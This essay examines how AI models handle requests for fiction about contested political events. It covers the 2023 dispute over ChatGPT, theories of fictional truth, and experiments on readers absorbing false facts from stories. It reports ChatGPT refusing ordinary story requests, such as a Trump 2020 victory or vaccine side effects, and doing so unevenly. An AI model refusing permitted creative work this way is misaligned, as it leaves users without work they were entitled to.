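# How AI models should treat requests for fiction about contested real-world events

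## The request and the dispute over it

AI models such as ChatGPT write stories, scripts and poems on request, and some requests concern real politics. A user may want a story in which the losing candidate wins, a scene from inside a disputed vote count, or a story in which a living politician takes a bribe. Many of these requests involve a contested event, meaning a real event whose outcome, facts or meaning a substantial group of people disputes, even if the evidence settles the matter. For example, Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, but many supporters of Donald Trump still deny it. The company that trains and releases a model, known as a lab, has to decide whether the model should write such a story as asked, write it with changes or an added note, or decline.

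### ChatGPT in January 2023

People began to argue publicly over that decision about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nate Hochman, a staff writer at the conservative American magazine National Review, asked the chatbot to "write a story where Trump beats Joe Biden in the 2020 election" and described the result in *ChatGPT Goes Woke*. ChatGPT refused with a banner reading "False Election Narrative Prohibited" and explained that it would not be appropriate to generate "a narrative based on false information". Hochman then asked for a story in which Hillary Clinton defeats Trump, which also did not happen, and ChatGPT wrote one in which many Americans celebrate her victory "as a step forward for women and minorities everywhere".

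Hochman then asked for stories on other subjects. ChatGPT refused to write about how Trump lost because of voter fraud, warning that such misinformation "undermines the integrity of the democratic process". Yet it wrote a story in which voter suppression cost Stacey Abrams, a Democrat, the 2018 race for governor of Georgia, saying that "the suppression was extensive enough that it proved determinant in the election". It refused a story about how Biden is corrupt, partly because Biden is a public figure, but produced a detailed account of corruption by Trump, who is also a public figure. It also refused two requests that had no counterpart on the other side, one for a story about the coronavirus vaccine having negative side effects (which vaccines do have, though mostly mild ones) and one for a story based on the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's claim that chemicals in water were turning frogs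 gay.

A post by Tim Meads, a writer at the conservative outlet Daily Wire, inspired these trials. Fox News reported that ChatGPT had written Meads a story in which Biden beat Trump in a debate and "showed humility and empathy". ChatGPT declined to write a story in which Trump won, saying that it should not depict "a fictional political victory of one candidate over the other", a reason that would also have ruled out the Biden story.

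Hochman did not defend the claims in the refused stories, and wrote that they were not all correct. He objected to a double standard. The prompts may not show this clearly, because some of the pairs were only roughly alike. The Trump request named the 2020 election. Hochman did not print the exact wording of the Clinton request, but the earlier user whose result he was checking had apparently asked only about "a presidential election". The passage he quoted from the Trump corruption piece also reads more like a summary of findings than invented narrative.

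A larger weakness is that Hochman reported one reply to each prompt, from one early model. Patterico, an American lawyer who blogs under that name, repeated several of the requests within weeks and got different results. *Is ChatGPT Woke?* (Patterico, 2023) reports that ChatGPT refused both corruption stories, in identical terms, when given Hochman's own wording. It also refused both election stories, a Trump victory in 2020 and a Clinton victory in 2016, when asked in slightly different words. Patterico wondered whether OpenAI had changed something after Hochman's article, but had no way of knowing.

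Later tests also suggest that a single refusal cannot show whether a model always refuses or only sometimes does. *The politics of AI*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, confirmed in mid-April 2023 that ChatGPT would write a poem about Biden but refuse to write one about Trump. In early May it wrote the Trump poem. ChatGPT's newer paid version sometimes answered "Support" and sometimes "Not support" to the same statement about prosecuting shoplifters, so the researchers gave the chatbot each statement in their published tables three times.

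OpenAI has long since replaced the model that Hochman used. Under its later rules, models should generally comply with creative requests, in keeping with OpenAI's stated aim that people should be able to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". The argument that the episode set off has continued.

### The argument that followed

The charge spread quickly. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023), in USA Today, reported that conservatives began putting questions to ChatGPT and posting the answers after the National Review article. Such home-made "experiments" became common enough that *Hijacking algorithmic bias* (Cohen and Toch, 2026) analysed those posted between February and June 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at the time that ChatGPT had "shortcomings around bias".

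Some critics of the charge disputed the evidence, while others accepted that the model leaned and defended the leaning. In Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone ‘Woke’*, Arthur Holland Michel of the Carnegie Council for Ethics and International Affairs called the evidence anecdotal, because people using such an open-ended system can pick out the cases that confirm what they already believe. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that every such system unavoidably embodies choices about whose values it will represent. Futurism added that OpenAI, as a company and not a government, was entitled to block baseless and harmful propaganda, though its rules still needed work. Labs also had a precedent to fear, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users induced it to post racist messages.

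Hochman replied in National Review (2023) that his critics were both denying the bias and approving of it. He argued that no model can be neutral on values, so the public should openly debate which values go into it, and a lab should not settle contested questions by declaring one side off limits. He cited a May 2022 Pew poll in which 60 per cent of Americans said that sex assigned at birth determines whether a person is a man or a woman, whereas ChatGPT answered that transgender women are women.

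The poll shows a model taking a side where the public is divided, but it is less relevant to the story requests. Who won in 2020 is a matter of fact, and majority opinion could not make a Trump victory true. Hochman made a better argument in the first article, observing that "write a story" is often an invitation to write something openly fictional. Vice did not address this argument. It described users as complaining that they couldn't get ChatGPT to "repeat lies and propaganda about Trump winning the 2020 election", which treats a request for a story as a request for an assertion.

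The dispute has since reached the US government. In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The New Republic's *AI Doesn't Spout MAGA Propaganda. No Wonder Donald Trump Hates It* attacked the order as an attempt to outlaw facts. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed that a company steering its chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. The New Republic objected that the administration would decide what counts as ideological.

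### Three questions in one dispute

Both camps tended to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether a story of this kind spreads false beliefs, how the lab's rules apply to it, and whether both political sides are treated alike.

ChatGPT refused requests on the grounds that the stories would be misinformation, which presupposes that some readers would come to believe part of them. This is more plausible for some requests than for others. Most adult Americans know who took office in January 2021, so a story in which the other man does contradicts something they remember. Few know in any detail how Georgia administered its 2018 election, so a reader of the Abrams story, which ChatGPT agreed to write, could accept its account of the cause without finding that it contradicted anything they knew. Experiments can test whether readers do pick up beliefs in this way.

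In January 2023, outsiders could find very little about the rules ChatGPT was meant to follow. OpenAI published part of its guidelines on political topics only on 16 February, together with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). OpenAI's guidelines required the people who rated ChatGPT's answers not to favour any political group, and the company described any biases that still emerged as "bugs, not features". By that standard, the uneven results Hochman reported were a fault, but the post did not specify which response in each pair was wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have fulfilled and sometimes fulfilled requests it should have refused, so the remedy might have been to write the Trump story or to withhold the Clinton one.

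Equal treatment does not settle that choice either. When Patterico used ChatGPT, it treated the parties identically but was of no use to anyone who wanted a story. A model that wrote every story Hochman requested would have been just as even-handed. Hochman quoted critics who replied that "reality has a liberal bias." On this view, a lab could in principle apply one rule against falsehood to everyone and still refuse one side more often, if that side asked for more false things. But this cannot explain the election stories, because Clinton did not win in 2016 and a rule against false outcomes would have blocked both requests.

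### How a lab shapes what a model will write

OpenAI may not have written a rule against stories about a Trump victory. A lab influences its models at several points, and most of them do not involve writing rules for particular requests.

OpenAI's 2023 post describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet. It learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, along with biases present in the text. In fine-tuning, the lab narrows the model's behaviour with the help of human reviewers, who rate possible answers to sample requests. Some of the guidance given to reviewers was specific ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and some was broad ("avoid taking a position on controversial topics"). Nobody can write guidance for every request, so the model generalises from the ratings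 to requests that no reviewer saw. A model whose reviewers rewarded caution about election misinformation might well extend that caution to election fiction, without anyone having intended it. The reviewers' own views can also influence the model, and Brookings quoted Altman as saying that the bias that made him most nervous was that of the raters.

Labs now also publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec and first released it in 2024; Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. A usage policy instead sets rules for what customers may do with the product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec states a target and does not claim that the company's models already meet it. OpenAI usually writes it to describe the behaviour it is aiming for up to three months ahead.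 Models can fall short because training lags behind a revision, because training has taught them something inconsistent with the text, or because they generalise in ways that nobody intended. Someone whose story a model has refused to write can still check the document to see whether the lab intended the refusal. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest revision, which reorganised the text around five values, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar in practice to the previous version.

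A third influence, added when the model is deployed, is the system prompt. This is a set of instructions that the lab, or a business building on the lab's model, places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A company that sells homework software to schools might use it to forbid stories about living politicians, while a publisher of political thrillers might use it to encourage them. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models are meant to give priority to OpenAI's, then the business's, then the user's. OpenAI has also promised not to use system prompts in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

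Finally, a lab can run separate filters that check requests and replies and can block them regardless of what the model would have done. In *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 2*, an introduction for non-specialists, Anderson lists such content moderation as one of four points of control, along with training data preparation, fine-tuning and prompt design.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to write all or part of what the user asked for. ChatGPT refused Hochman's first request entirely. A model that offers the same plot with an invented candidate in Trump's place has partly refused, even if the reply is friendly and contains a finished story. Anyone who tests a chatbot through its public website is testing all the layers together, and often can't tell which one produced a refusal. Keyes acknowledged this uncertainty about the 2023 examples, saying that they might be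 the "raw" output of ChatGPT or the result of developers stepping in.

### Fictional frame, alternate history and dramatisation

Hochman's point about the phrase "write a story" depends on what a reader can see. A text's fictional frame is the set of signals, inside the text or around it, that show a reader it is invented, such as the words "a novel" on a book's cover. In a chat window, the user's request is also such a signal, since the person who asked for a story knows that the reply is one. But the story can be copied without the request. The sentences that Hochman quoted from the Clinton story could have come from a newspaper in November 2016 if Clinton had won, and someone who read them in a copied extract would have to rely on knowing that she lost to recognize them as fiction.

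An alternate history is a story that openly changes a known outcome, and it depends on readers knowing the real one. Examples include the story in which Clinton defeats Trump and the one ChatGPT refused to write, in which Trump defeats Biden.

A dramatisation keeps the known outcome and invents scenes, motives or causes. In the story about Abrams, she loses, as she did in 2018, but how she loses is invented. The refused story about voter fraud has the same structure, since Trump loses in it and only the reason is false. Both stories keep the real winner, so a reader can't tell from the result that anything was invented.

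## Sorting the request: what the story claims and whether it could pass as a report

Before deciding how to answer, a model can check what the story departs from, whether an ordinary reader could see the departure, whether someone could copy the text and pass it off as news, and whether a vote or a crisis is under way.

### Four questions to ask of a request

Some stories contradict settled facts, such as who won the 2020 election. Others take a side on a question that is still open. People still argue about how many votes Stacey Abrams lost because of Georgia's election rules in 2018, so a story in which she lost the governorship because of them may or may not be wrong. A story may also keep to the facts and dispute only their meaning. Hardly anyone denies that a crowd broke into the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but Americans disagree about whether to call it an insurrection. A novelist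 could describe that afternoon from the point of view of a rioter who thinks he is saving his country, without getting any facts wrong.

Courts and election officials examined the allegations of fraud in the 2020 election and found nothing that could have changed the result. A story in which fraud decides the election therefore contradicts settled facts, as does a story in which Trump wins it. Whether the facts are settled matters if the model adds a note before or after a story to tell readers that it is invented or what really happened. The model can give the truth on a settled matter, but on an open one it can only say that people disagree.

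Ordinary readers rely largely on memory to notice where a story departs from fact, so most will recognise the changed outcome in an alternate history but not the invented cause in a dramatisation. If a county official in the story secretly alters the totals overnight and Biden then wins, the secrecy explains why the reader has never heard of it. The lack of public evidence then fits the plot, when it ought to count against the story. Readers are also unlikely to spot the invention in a scene where a living politician takes a bribe, since few know where that politician was that evening.

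An alternate history can also contain claims of this less visible kind. If Trump wins in the story because a judge throws out thousands of forged ballots, readers will know that the victory is invented but may still believe that the forgery happened. The model therefore has to check the causes in a story as well as its ending. It should also consider how well people know the event. Most readers couldn't say who lost a county sheriff's race ten years ago, so they wouldn't recognize a story in which the loser wins as alternate history.

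The form of the text affects whether someone could pass it off as news. A user who asks for "a news report announcing that Trump has won" gets a headline and quotations that anyone can paste into a social media post. A short story told from a campaign aide's point of view is harder to misuse, though a novelist may include a fake bulletin that someone could copy out of the chapter. People who favor permissive handling can fairly reply that any fiction can be taken out of context, and that a hoaxer can write a fake headline without help. These are good reasons not to refuse a whole story because of one paragraph, but they are less convincing when the user wants only the bulletin, or two hundred versions of it.

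Timing can change the answers to the earlier questions. On election night nobody knows who has won, so a bulletin naming a winner doesn't contradict anything readers already know, and people may act on it before anyone corrects it. Four years later the same text would be an obvious alternate history. It is hard to say when a vote is "under way", because American campaigns can last more than a year. A model that was cautious throughout would withhold political satire when people most want it. Extra caution is easier to defend during the last days of voting and the count, and for texts about the vote itself.

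### Why fiction is not lying

ChatGPT refused to write about a Trump victory because the narrative would be false, but that reason applies to every novel, and we don't consider novelists liars. Searle (1975) explained why in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* by comparing a *New York Times* article with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a lieutenant is pottering in a Dublin garden in 1916.

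John Searle, an American philosopher, listed the rules that bound the journalist because she was making assertions. She committed herself to the truth of what she wrote. She also had to believe it and be able to give evidence for it, and it could not be already obvious to her and her readers. None of these rules applied to Murdoch. She made no mistake if the lieutenant never existed, and she was not insincere if she didn't believe he did.

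Murdoch was pretending to make assertions in the way that someone playing charades pretends to be Nixon. Unlike someone who impersonates Nixon to get past the Secret Service, the player is not deceiving anyone. The words in fiction keep their ordinary meanings, but a shared convention suspends the commitments that normally come with them.

On Searle's account, the author's intention makes a text fiction, so nothing in its wording or grammar can identify it as fiction. A reader who finds a copied extract has to guess at that intention. The user of an AI model can also change the intention afterwards, by asking for a story and then posting the same text as news to deceive people.

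Novelists commit themselves to some things about the real world. Murdoch really referred to Dublin, and Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Sherlock Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route. Searle identified an author's commitments by asking what would count as a mistake, and the answer varies with the genre. A fairy tale commits its author to very little, but a political thriller that gives Georgia the wrong number of electoral votes contains an error. An author can also use a story to convey a sincere claim, so a story about a stolen election may be a real accusation even when the user asks for it as a story.

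### What readers bring to a story and take from it

No author writes down everything that is true in a story, so readers fill in the rest. *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) proposes that a statement is true in a story if it is true in the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and everything else is as close as possible to our own world. If Trump wins the 2020 election in a story, his term still lasts four years, even if the author never mentions it, because a different length would be an unnecessary change.

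David Lewis, also an American philosopher, allowed an alternative in which the relevant worlds are those closest to what the author's community believes. The two versions usually agree, but they can differ over a contested event. Suppose a thriller set in 2021 includes nothing about how officials counted the votes. If readers start from the real world, the count in the thriller was honest, but if they start from the community's beliefs, the answer depends on whether that community thinks someone rigged it.

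In *The real foundation of fictional worlds* (2017), Stacie Friend defends the "reality assumption" that everything true in reality is also true in a story unless the work excludes it. One of her reasons for starting from reality rather than from a community's beliefs is that those beliefs leave too many gaps. A reader puzzled by a reference to a Tudor event in Hilary Mantel's novel *Wolf Hall* should find out what happened, and a poll of the public would be little help. The example also shows why dramatisation is difficult for readers, since someone who knows little Tudor history can't tell which scenes Mantel invented.

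Several experiments support the view that readers do this habitually. In one by Weisberg and Goodstein (2009), which Friend describes, people read three stories and judged whether real facts that the text didn't mention also held in each story. They accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts for the most realistic story, but only about half of the scientific ones for the others. They were less willing to carry over facts that could easily have been different, such as which city is the US capital, and most political facts are of that kind.

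Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, considered what readers take away from a story. An author and readers may understand that the story will not contradict what the author believes, at least on general questions. Lewis imagined extending this understanding to particular people, in an insider's political exposé with characters called "Nicksen" and "Hague". Readers could learn real secrets from such a book, or absorb falsehoods if the insider was mistaken or wanted to deceive them. A model therefore changes very little if it declines to name a politician but offers the same plot with a transparent pseudonym.

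Lewis also noted that people who have absorbed plenty of misleading evidence may be ready for "falsehoods that need only be stated to be believed". Someone who has heard for years that an election was rigged is in that position, and a story could supply the missing details. According to *Memory of fictional information* (2023), people usually keep fact and fiction apart. The paper proposes several mental mechanisms that separate the two but still let people accept some fictional claims as fact.

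### Fiction that people took for fact

*Report from Iron Mountain*, published in 1967, purported to be the leaked findings of a secret government study group that had concluded lasting peace would probably be bad for society. Its author, the satirist Leonard Lewin, admitted the hoax in 1972. Some people on the far right went on treating it as genuine, and Lewin eventually sued a publisher that had reprinted it as though it were a government document. The book presented a made-up secret that readers couldn't check in the form of an official report. Lewin's confession did not help much, because anyone who believed in the secret could dismiss the confession as part of the cover-up.

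Belgian television viewers had much less time to think. On the evening of 13 December 2006 RTBF, the public broadcaster for French speakers, interrupted its programmes for a special bulletin. Its regular newsreader announced that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of the country, was about to declare independence, and a reporter outside the palace added that the king had left Belgium. RTBF wanted to provoke a debate about the country's future. According to *Die Spaltung Belgiens als Fernsehfiktion* (Jäckel and Pauly, 2009), a caption reading "This may not be fiction" appeared for three seconds at the start, after RTBF's legal department objected to the project. A permanent caption stating plainly that the broadcast was fiction appeared only from the 33rd minute.

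RTBF then ran a text-message poll in which 89 per cent of respondents said they believed the report for at least a while. The poll covered only people who stayed for the discussion programme afterwards and chose to reply, so it is a poor guide to the whole audience. Telephone companies recorded 46 per cent more landline calls at about 8.45 pm than on a comparable Wednesday, which is a clearer sign of alarm, or at least of excitement.

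Viewers of an alternate history ought to recognise that its outcome is false, but RTBF set its story of Flemish independence in the present, so viewers could not check it against their memory of what had happened. Experts had warned the producer that such a declaration of independence had no constitutional basis. Jäckel and Pauly also point out that thousands of people were supposedly celebrating in Antwerp three minutes after the vote. A specialist or a very attentive viewer might have noticed these flaws, but an ordinary viewer, surprised by a familiar newsreader in his usual studio, could easily have missed them.

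The most famous example of fiction being mistaken for news is much weaker than its reputation. On 30 October 1938, CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, partly in the form of news bulletins about a Martian invasion, and newspapers reported a mass panic. The media scholars Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers exaggerated the panic because they feared competition from radio. Their case, which the journalism institute Poynter summarises, includes a survey CBS commissioned the next day, which found that few people had tuned in.

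*When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) draws on work by the historian A. Brad Schwartz and others to estimate that, even on a generous reading, fewer than 50 people fled outside in panic, in a country of about 130 million. Some of them may have been reacting to anxious telephone calls from relatives. Other listeners could have believed the bulletins and stayed at home, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people Welles fooled. It does mean that the supposed panic is no basis for restricting fiction.

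### Satire and AI-made stories

Satirical news sites regularly publish invented stories in the form of reports. *Too many people think satirical news is real* (Ohio State News, 2019) describes a six-month survey project by the communication researchers Garrett, Bond and Poulsen. Every two weeks they picked ten of the most widely shared false political stories and asked more than 800 Americans whether claims drawn from them were true. Of the 120 falsehoods, 23 came from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site. For eight of them, at least 15 per cent of Republicans said the claim was definitely true. Another nine falsehoods came from The Onion, and Democrats were more often mistaken about these. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, then an adviser to Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

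The researchers asked people about the claims without showing them the articles, so the figures don't give the share of readers whom satire fooled. Someone who had never seen The Onion's piece could have decided that the remark sounded like Conway. The figures are still evidence against the view that satire is easy to spot. The conservative columnist David French had objected to a fact-check of a Babylon Bee article because it was "obvious satire. Obvious." But the claims that people accepted tended to suit what they already thought of the other party, and a reader who finds a claim plausible has little reason to look for signs that it is satire.

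People now use AI to invent large numbers of scenes about public figures, many of them involving Karoline Leavitt, Trump's press secretary. In April 2025 a YouTube channel posted a story in which the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel throws her off his show. Citing the fact-checking site Snopes, MEAWW's *Did Jimmy Kimmel kick Karoline Leavitt off his show* reported that the video was apparently made with AI and that a note called the channel's stories "entirely fictional". The video had more than 73,000 views, according to the entertainment site Sportskeeda, and the story then circulated on TikTok and Facebook as a rumour.

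The fictional frame often disappears when people repost such material. Duke (2025), in *Video Of Italy's Prime Minister Meloni Describing Trump's Smell, Flatulence*, traced an insulting speech to a TikTok video that its creator had labelled as AI-generated. Other accounts shared it without the label. Some creators make the disclaimer hard to see even in the original. According to MEAWW's *Are videos claiming Karoline Leavitt was slapped by a judge in court*, a video in which a judge slaps Leavitt showed its disclaimer for a fraction of a second.

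People can mistake fiction for fact even when it is clearly labeled. Duke (2026), in *Karoline Leavitt Did NOT Embarrass CNN's 'Caitlyn Collins'*, examined an invented clash in the White House press room that people had believed, although the image carried the words "nothing on this page is real". The man who ran the page had a long history of tricking conservatives into sharing made-up content, so he may have expected them to overlook the warning.

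Other stories never had a frame. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that someone in Vietnam had used AI tools to write a Facebook story about a televised clash between Leavitt and Paul McCartney, in which Leavitt was a senator. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) covers an investigation by Belgian and Dutch journalists, who found more than 750 Facebook pages of AI-generated stories, with almost a million posts over two years. Many were harmless tales about family life, but others falsely announced the deaths of celebrities, and some dealt with politics. The people running such pages are closer to Searle's impostor than to his novelist. But the argument that a hoaxer needs no help from a model fails here, because nobody could have typed almost a million posts by hand.

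Some of this confusion arises close to a vote. On 15 October 2026, less than three weeks before the US midterm elections, Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Accuse Ukraine Of Midterm Election Interference* (2026) explained that the accusation came from a satirical website. The satirical story was about something Trump had supposedly just said, so readers could not check it against memory.

These cases can't show how often people mistake stories for fact. Fact-checkers look for stories that have already caused confusion, and nobody counts the ones that users request, read and forget. View counts don't measure belief, and some people share things they know to be false. Many of the recent examples were videos or images that someone had published to attract an audience, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for a story about the 2020 election may never show it to anyone.

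### How common requests compare

Applied to some typical requests, the four questions give these answers:

| Request | What the story departs from | Would an ordinary reader notice? | Could the text pass as news? | During a vote or crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novel in which Trump wins in 2020 | A settled outcome | Yes, from memory | Only in short extracts | Little change |
| A story in which secret fraud decides the 2020 election | Settled facts about the count | Often not, because the winner is correct | Depends on the form | Riskier if similar accusations are circulating |
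| A story in which voter suppression costs Abrams the 2018 election | Facts still in dispute | Often not, because the winner is correct | Depends on the form | Riskier if similar accusations are circulating |
| A scene in which a living politician takes a bribe | The politician's real conduct, so far as anyone knows it | Rarely | Easily, if short and written as a report | Riskier if the politician is a candidate |
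| The Capitol riot as a participant saw it | Only the meaning of agreed facts | There may be nothing false to notice | Unlikely, though it might pass as a memoir | Little change |
| A bulletin naming the winner of an unfinished count | An outcome that nobody knows yet | No | Yes | Riskiest of all |

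## What readers take from stories as fact

For more than thirty years, psychologists have planted errors in short stories and questioned readers afterwards to test whether fiction can leave people with false beliefs. Readers come to believe some of the errors, even when they know the story is fiction. But most of the errors were small factual claims that characters made in passing, so the results apply more to the background details of a political story than to its premise.

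### How the experiments work

A typical experiment starts with a simple fact, such as the capital of Russia. The researchers write three versions of a story. A character gives the capital as Moscow in the first and St Petersburg in the second, and the third doesn't mention it. The second version contains a story error, meaning a story's false statement about the real world, which a reader may later repeat as fact. Each participant reads one version, works on something unrelated for a few minutes, and then takes a general knowledge test that includes a question about Russia's capital. The third version's readers show how many people would answer St Petersburg anyway, and any excess among the second version's readers comes from the story.

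Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, ran three experiments on what people learn from stories. People who had read a correct fact in a story gave the correct answer more often, and people who had read an error gave the wrong answer more often. This happened with fairly well-known facts as well as obscure ones. Rereading the stories made the effect larger, so it did not help people catch the mistakes. A week later, the stories had the most influence on questions people had already answered in the first session, perhaps because writing down a wrong answer is a way of practising it.

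The participants knew they were using the stories. Yet reading a story also made them more likely to believe they had known the answer before the experiment, even when it was a wrong answer that people rarely give without reading the story. People can therefore remember where they read something and still think the story only confirmed what they already knew.

Stories can mislead readers even about facts they already know. Lisa Fazio and her colleagues tested this in *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013). According to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, participants first took an online quiz and rated their confidence in each answer. Two weeks later they read two stories. In one, a character wrongly mentioned in passing that the Indian Ocean was the world's largest. When participants took the quiz again, they gave wrong answers to questions they had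 got right before, including those they had answered with the highest confidence. The errors had as much effect on facts people had known as on facts they hadn't.

Many of these studies used students, but *Learning facts from fiction*, by Marsh, Balota and Roediger, found that story errors also misled healthy older adults. *Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world* (2022) provides short stories for other researchers to use, in which people discuss true and false claims. It first measured how many Americans could already tell the true claims from the false ones, using online samples that included one matched to the US census, and then confirmed that reading the stories changed people's judgements.

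### How many more wrong answers

In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013), participants read "The Kidnapping", a 19-page story set at an American college, in which the characters discuss sixteen everyday topics. For each reader, about half of the characters' claims were true and the rest were false, such as that mental illness is contagious or that seat belts do not save lives. The topics were familiar enough that another group of students, shown both the true and false forms of each claim, picked the true one 92 per cent of the time.

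After reading, the participants spent seven and a half minutes on puzzles and then judged whether various statements were true in everyday life. A second group made the same judgements after reading an unrelated detective story, and a third group read "The Kidnapping" with a pencil and instructions to correct any factual mistakes.

| What participants had read | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|
| An unrelated story | 14.5% |
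| The true form of the claim | 14.5% |
| The false form of the claim | 29.4% |
| The false form, while correcting mistakes | 18.5% |

Suppose someone reads a story with eight false claims. The reader would misjudge about 1.2 of them (8 × 0.145) without any influence from the fiction, going by the rate for the unrelated story. The reader would misjudge about 2.4 (8 × 0.294) at the rate for false claims. The story therefore adds about 1.2 wrong answers out of eight, or 15 in every hundred.

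Both sides of the dispute over ChatGPT could cite these numbers. The story doubled the error rate on matters that nearly everyone understands, a surprisingly large effect for something read in one sitting. But readers still judged correctly about seven times in ten, and about half of their mistakes would have happened without the story. Each group had only 28 students, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

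The characters in "The Kidnapping" also gave reasons for their claims. One argued that a seat belt could trap a person who needed to get out of a car quickly. These reasons make the story more like political fiction, in which a character usually explains how the votes disappeared, but some readers may have been persuaded by the argument instead of simply remembering the claim. Rapp and colleagues recognised this problem and removed the reasons from the story for a later experiment.

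Participants who had to correct the text made fewer mistakes afterwards, and the benefit came from the errors they had caught. They misjudged 10.7 per cent of the false claims they had edited, against 26.4 per cent of those they had missed. Part of this gap must reflect what people already knew, since a reader who is sure that seat belts save lives is more likely both to correct a false claim about them and to answer the later question correctly. Even though these participants were looking for mistakes, they corrected only about half of the false claims.

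### Partly absorbed, partly kept apart

Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice had used "The Kidnapping" more than twenty years earlier, in *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991). In the story, a student's friends and parents stage his kidnapping by a radical political group. Readers took longer to judge a claim about the real world, such as whether mental illness is contagious, if a character had stated the false version. A second experiment found signs that readers nevertheless stored the story's information separately from the rest of their knowledge. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that people form "hybrid representations" of what they read in fiction, absorbing some of it and keeping some of it separate.

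*Memory of fictional information* describes a novel as a collection of pieces, each of which a reader may regard as fact or invention. In a thriller, the president may be real, the assassin invented and the layout of the White House accurate. Readers who disbelieved everything in a novel would lose a good deal of correct information, so they have to sort the pieces, and they may accept a plausible false one as true.

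A claim in a story should gain influence over time if readers at first regard it as fiction and later forget where they read it. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) tested this with 81 people in Germany, using a translation of "The Kidnapping" set in Heidelberg with an added love story. Some participants rated their agreement with the claims immediately after reading and others two weeks later, while a control group read an extract from an unrelated novel. On a nine-point scale, false claims moved readers away from the truth by an average of 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims had no reliable effect at either time.

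The study gives good evidence that the effect lasts for two weeks, but weaker evidence that it grows. Appel and Richter tested different people at the two times, with 29 in each group. Their statistical test compared the gap between true and false claims. This gap widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points, partly because agreement rose slightly among people who had read the true versions. For the false claims alone, the paper's figures put the increase at only about one and a half times its standard error, and researchers usually look for about twice. Readers' certainty also fell immediately after they read false claims and seemed to recover by the second week. That would mean they had moved further from the truth and no longer felt any doubt about it, but the change in certainty was not statistically significant either.

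### Why readers repeat story errors

One explanation is that people remember a claim and forget where it came from. Appel and Richter relied on this, citing evidence that readers are good at identifying which answers came from a story shortly after reading it, but worse after a week. They acknowledged that they had not tested the explanation directly, which they could have done by, for example, reminding people of the source before questioning them.

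Forgetting the source can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistakes when they remember it. The students in the 2003 experiments knew that they were using the stories. Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, read stories to children in the early school years. Only the older children repeated the errors on a later test, although they were better than the younger ones at remembering where they had heard things. They were apparently more likely to learn the false facts in the first place. *Memory of fictional information* also argues that people need other ways of telling fact from fiction, such as reasoning about the content. Such reasoning can show that a remembered unicorn came from a story, but it doesn't help with a corrupt county clerk, who could be real.

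A second explanation is that the story's answer comes to mind more easily. Reading that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia creates a new association, which may block the correct answer, Moscow, if it is fresher than the old one. People also tend to believe statements that feel familiar. Brashier, Fazio and colleagues showed in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repeating a false statement makes people more inclined to believe it even when they know better, because they sometimes rely on the feeling of ease instead of what they know. According to *More than true or false*, people also judge truth by how often the things they hear turn out to be true and by whether a claim fits what they remember. These habits are sensible in daily life, where most statements are accurate, but they work badly when a falsehood is plausible.

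The third explanation is that people rarely check what they read against what they know. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), even when Marsh and Fazio asked readers to press a key each time they noticed an error, the readers still repeated some errors, though fewer. Calling a story fiction also does not seem to change how people read it. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (2017), Hartung, Withers and colleagues gave 1,742 people a story introduced as based on either true or fictional events and found no differences in reading behaviour.

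Some psychologists blame this lack of checking on transportation, their term for a reader's absorption in a story. They think absorbed readers judge a claim by whether it fits the world of the story rather than the real one. If so, a story should mislead readers more than a list of the same claims. Fazio, Dolan and Marsh compared the two in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015) and found the opposite. People rated the story as more engaging but repeated more errors after reading the list. Readers of a story concentrate on how the events fit together, so they are less likely to remember a minor detail, true or false. The story misled people more when they had to fill in missing letters as they read, which forced them to attend to individual words.

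The comparison with lists counts against the view that fiction is an especially dangerous way to spread false information. A lab that refused political stories for this reason would have to worry at least as much about errors in the summaries and study notes its models routinely write. The result applies less clearly to a false claim that drives the plot. Readers may skim past a wrong date, but they are unlikely to miss forged ballots that the story is about, and following the plot ought to help them remember the forgery. Appel and Richter (2010), in *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion*, note that earlier studies found changes in belief about a story's central theme as well as about information that had little to do with the plot.

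### George Washington's election

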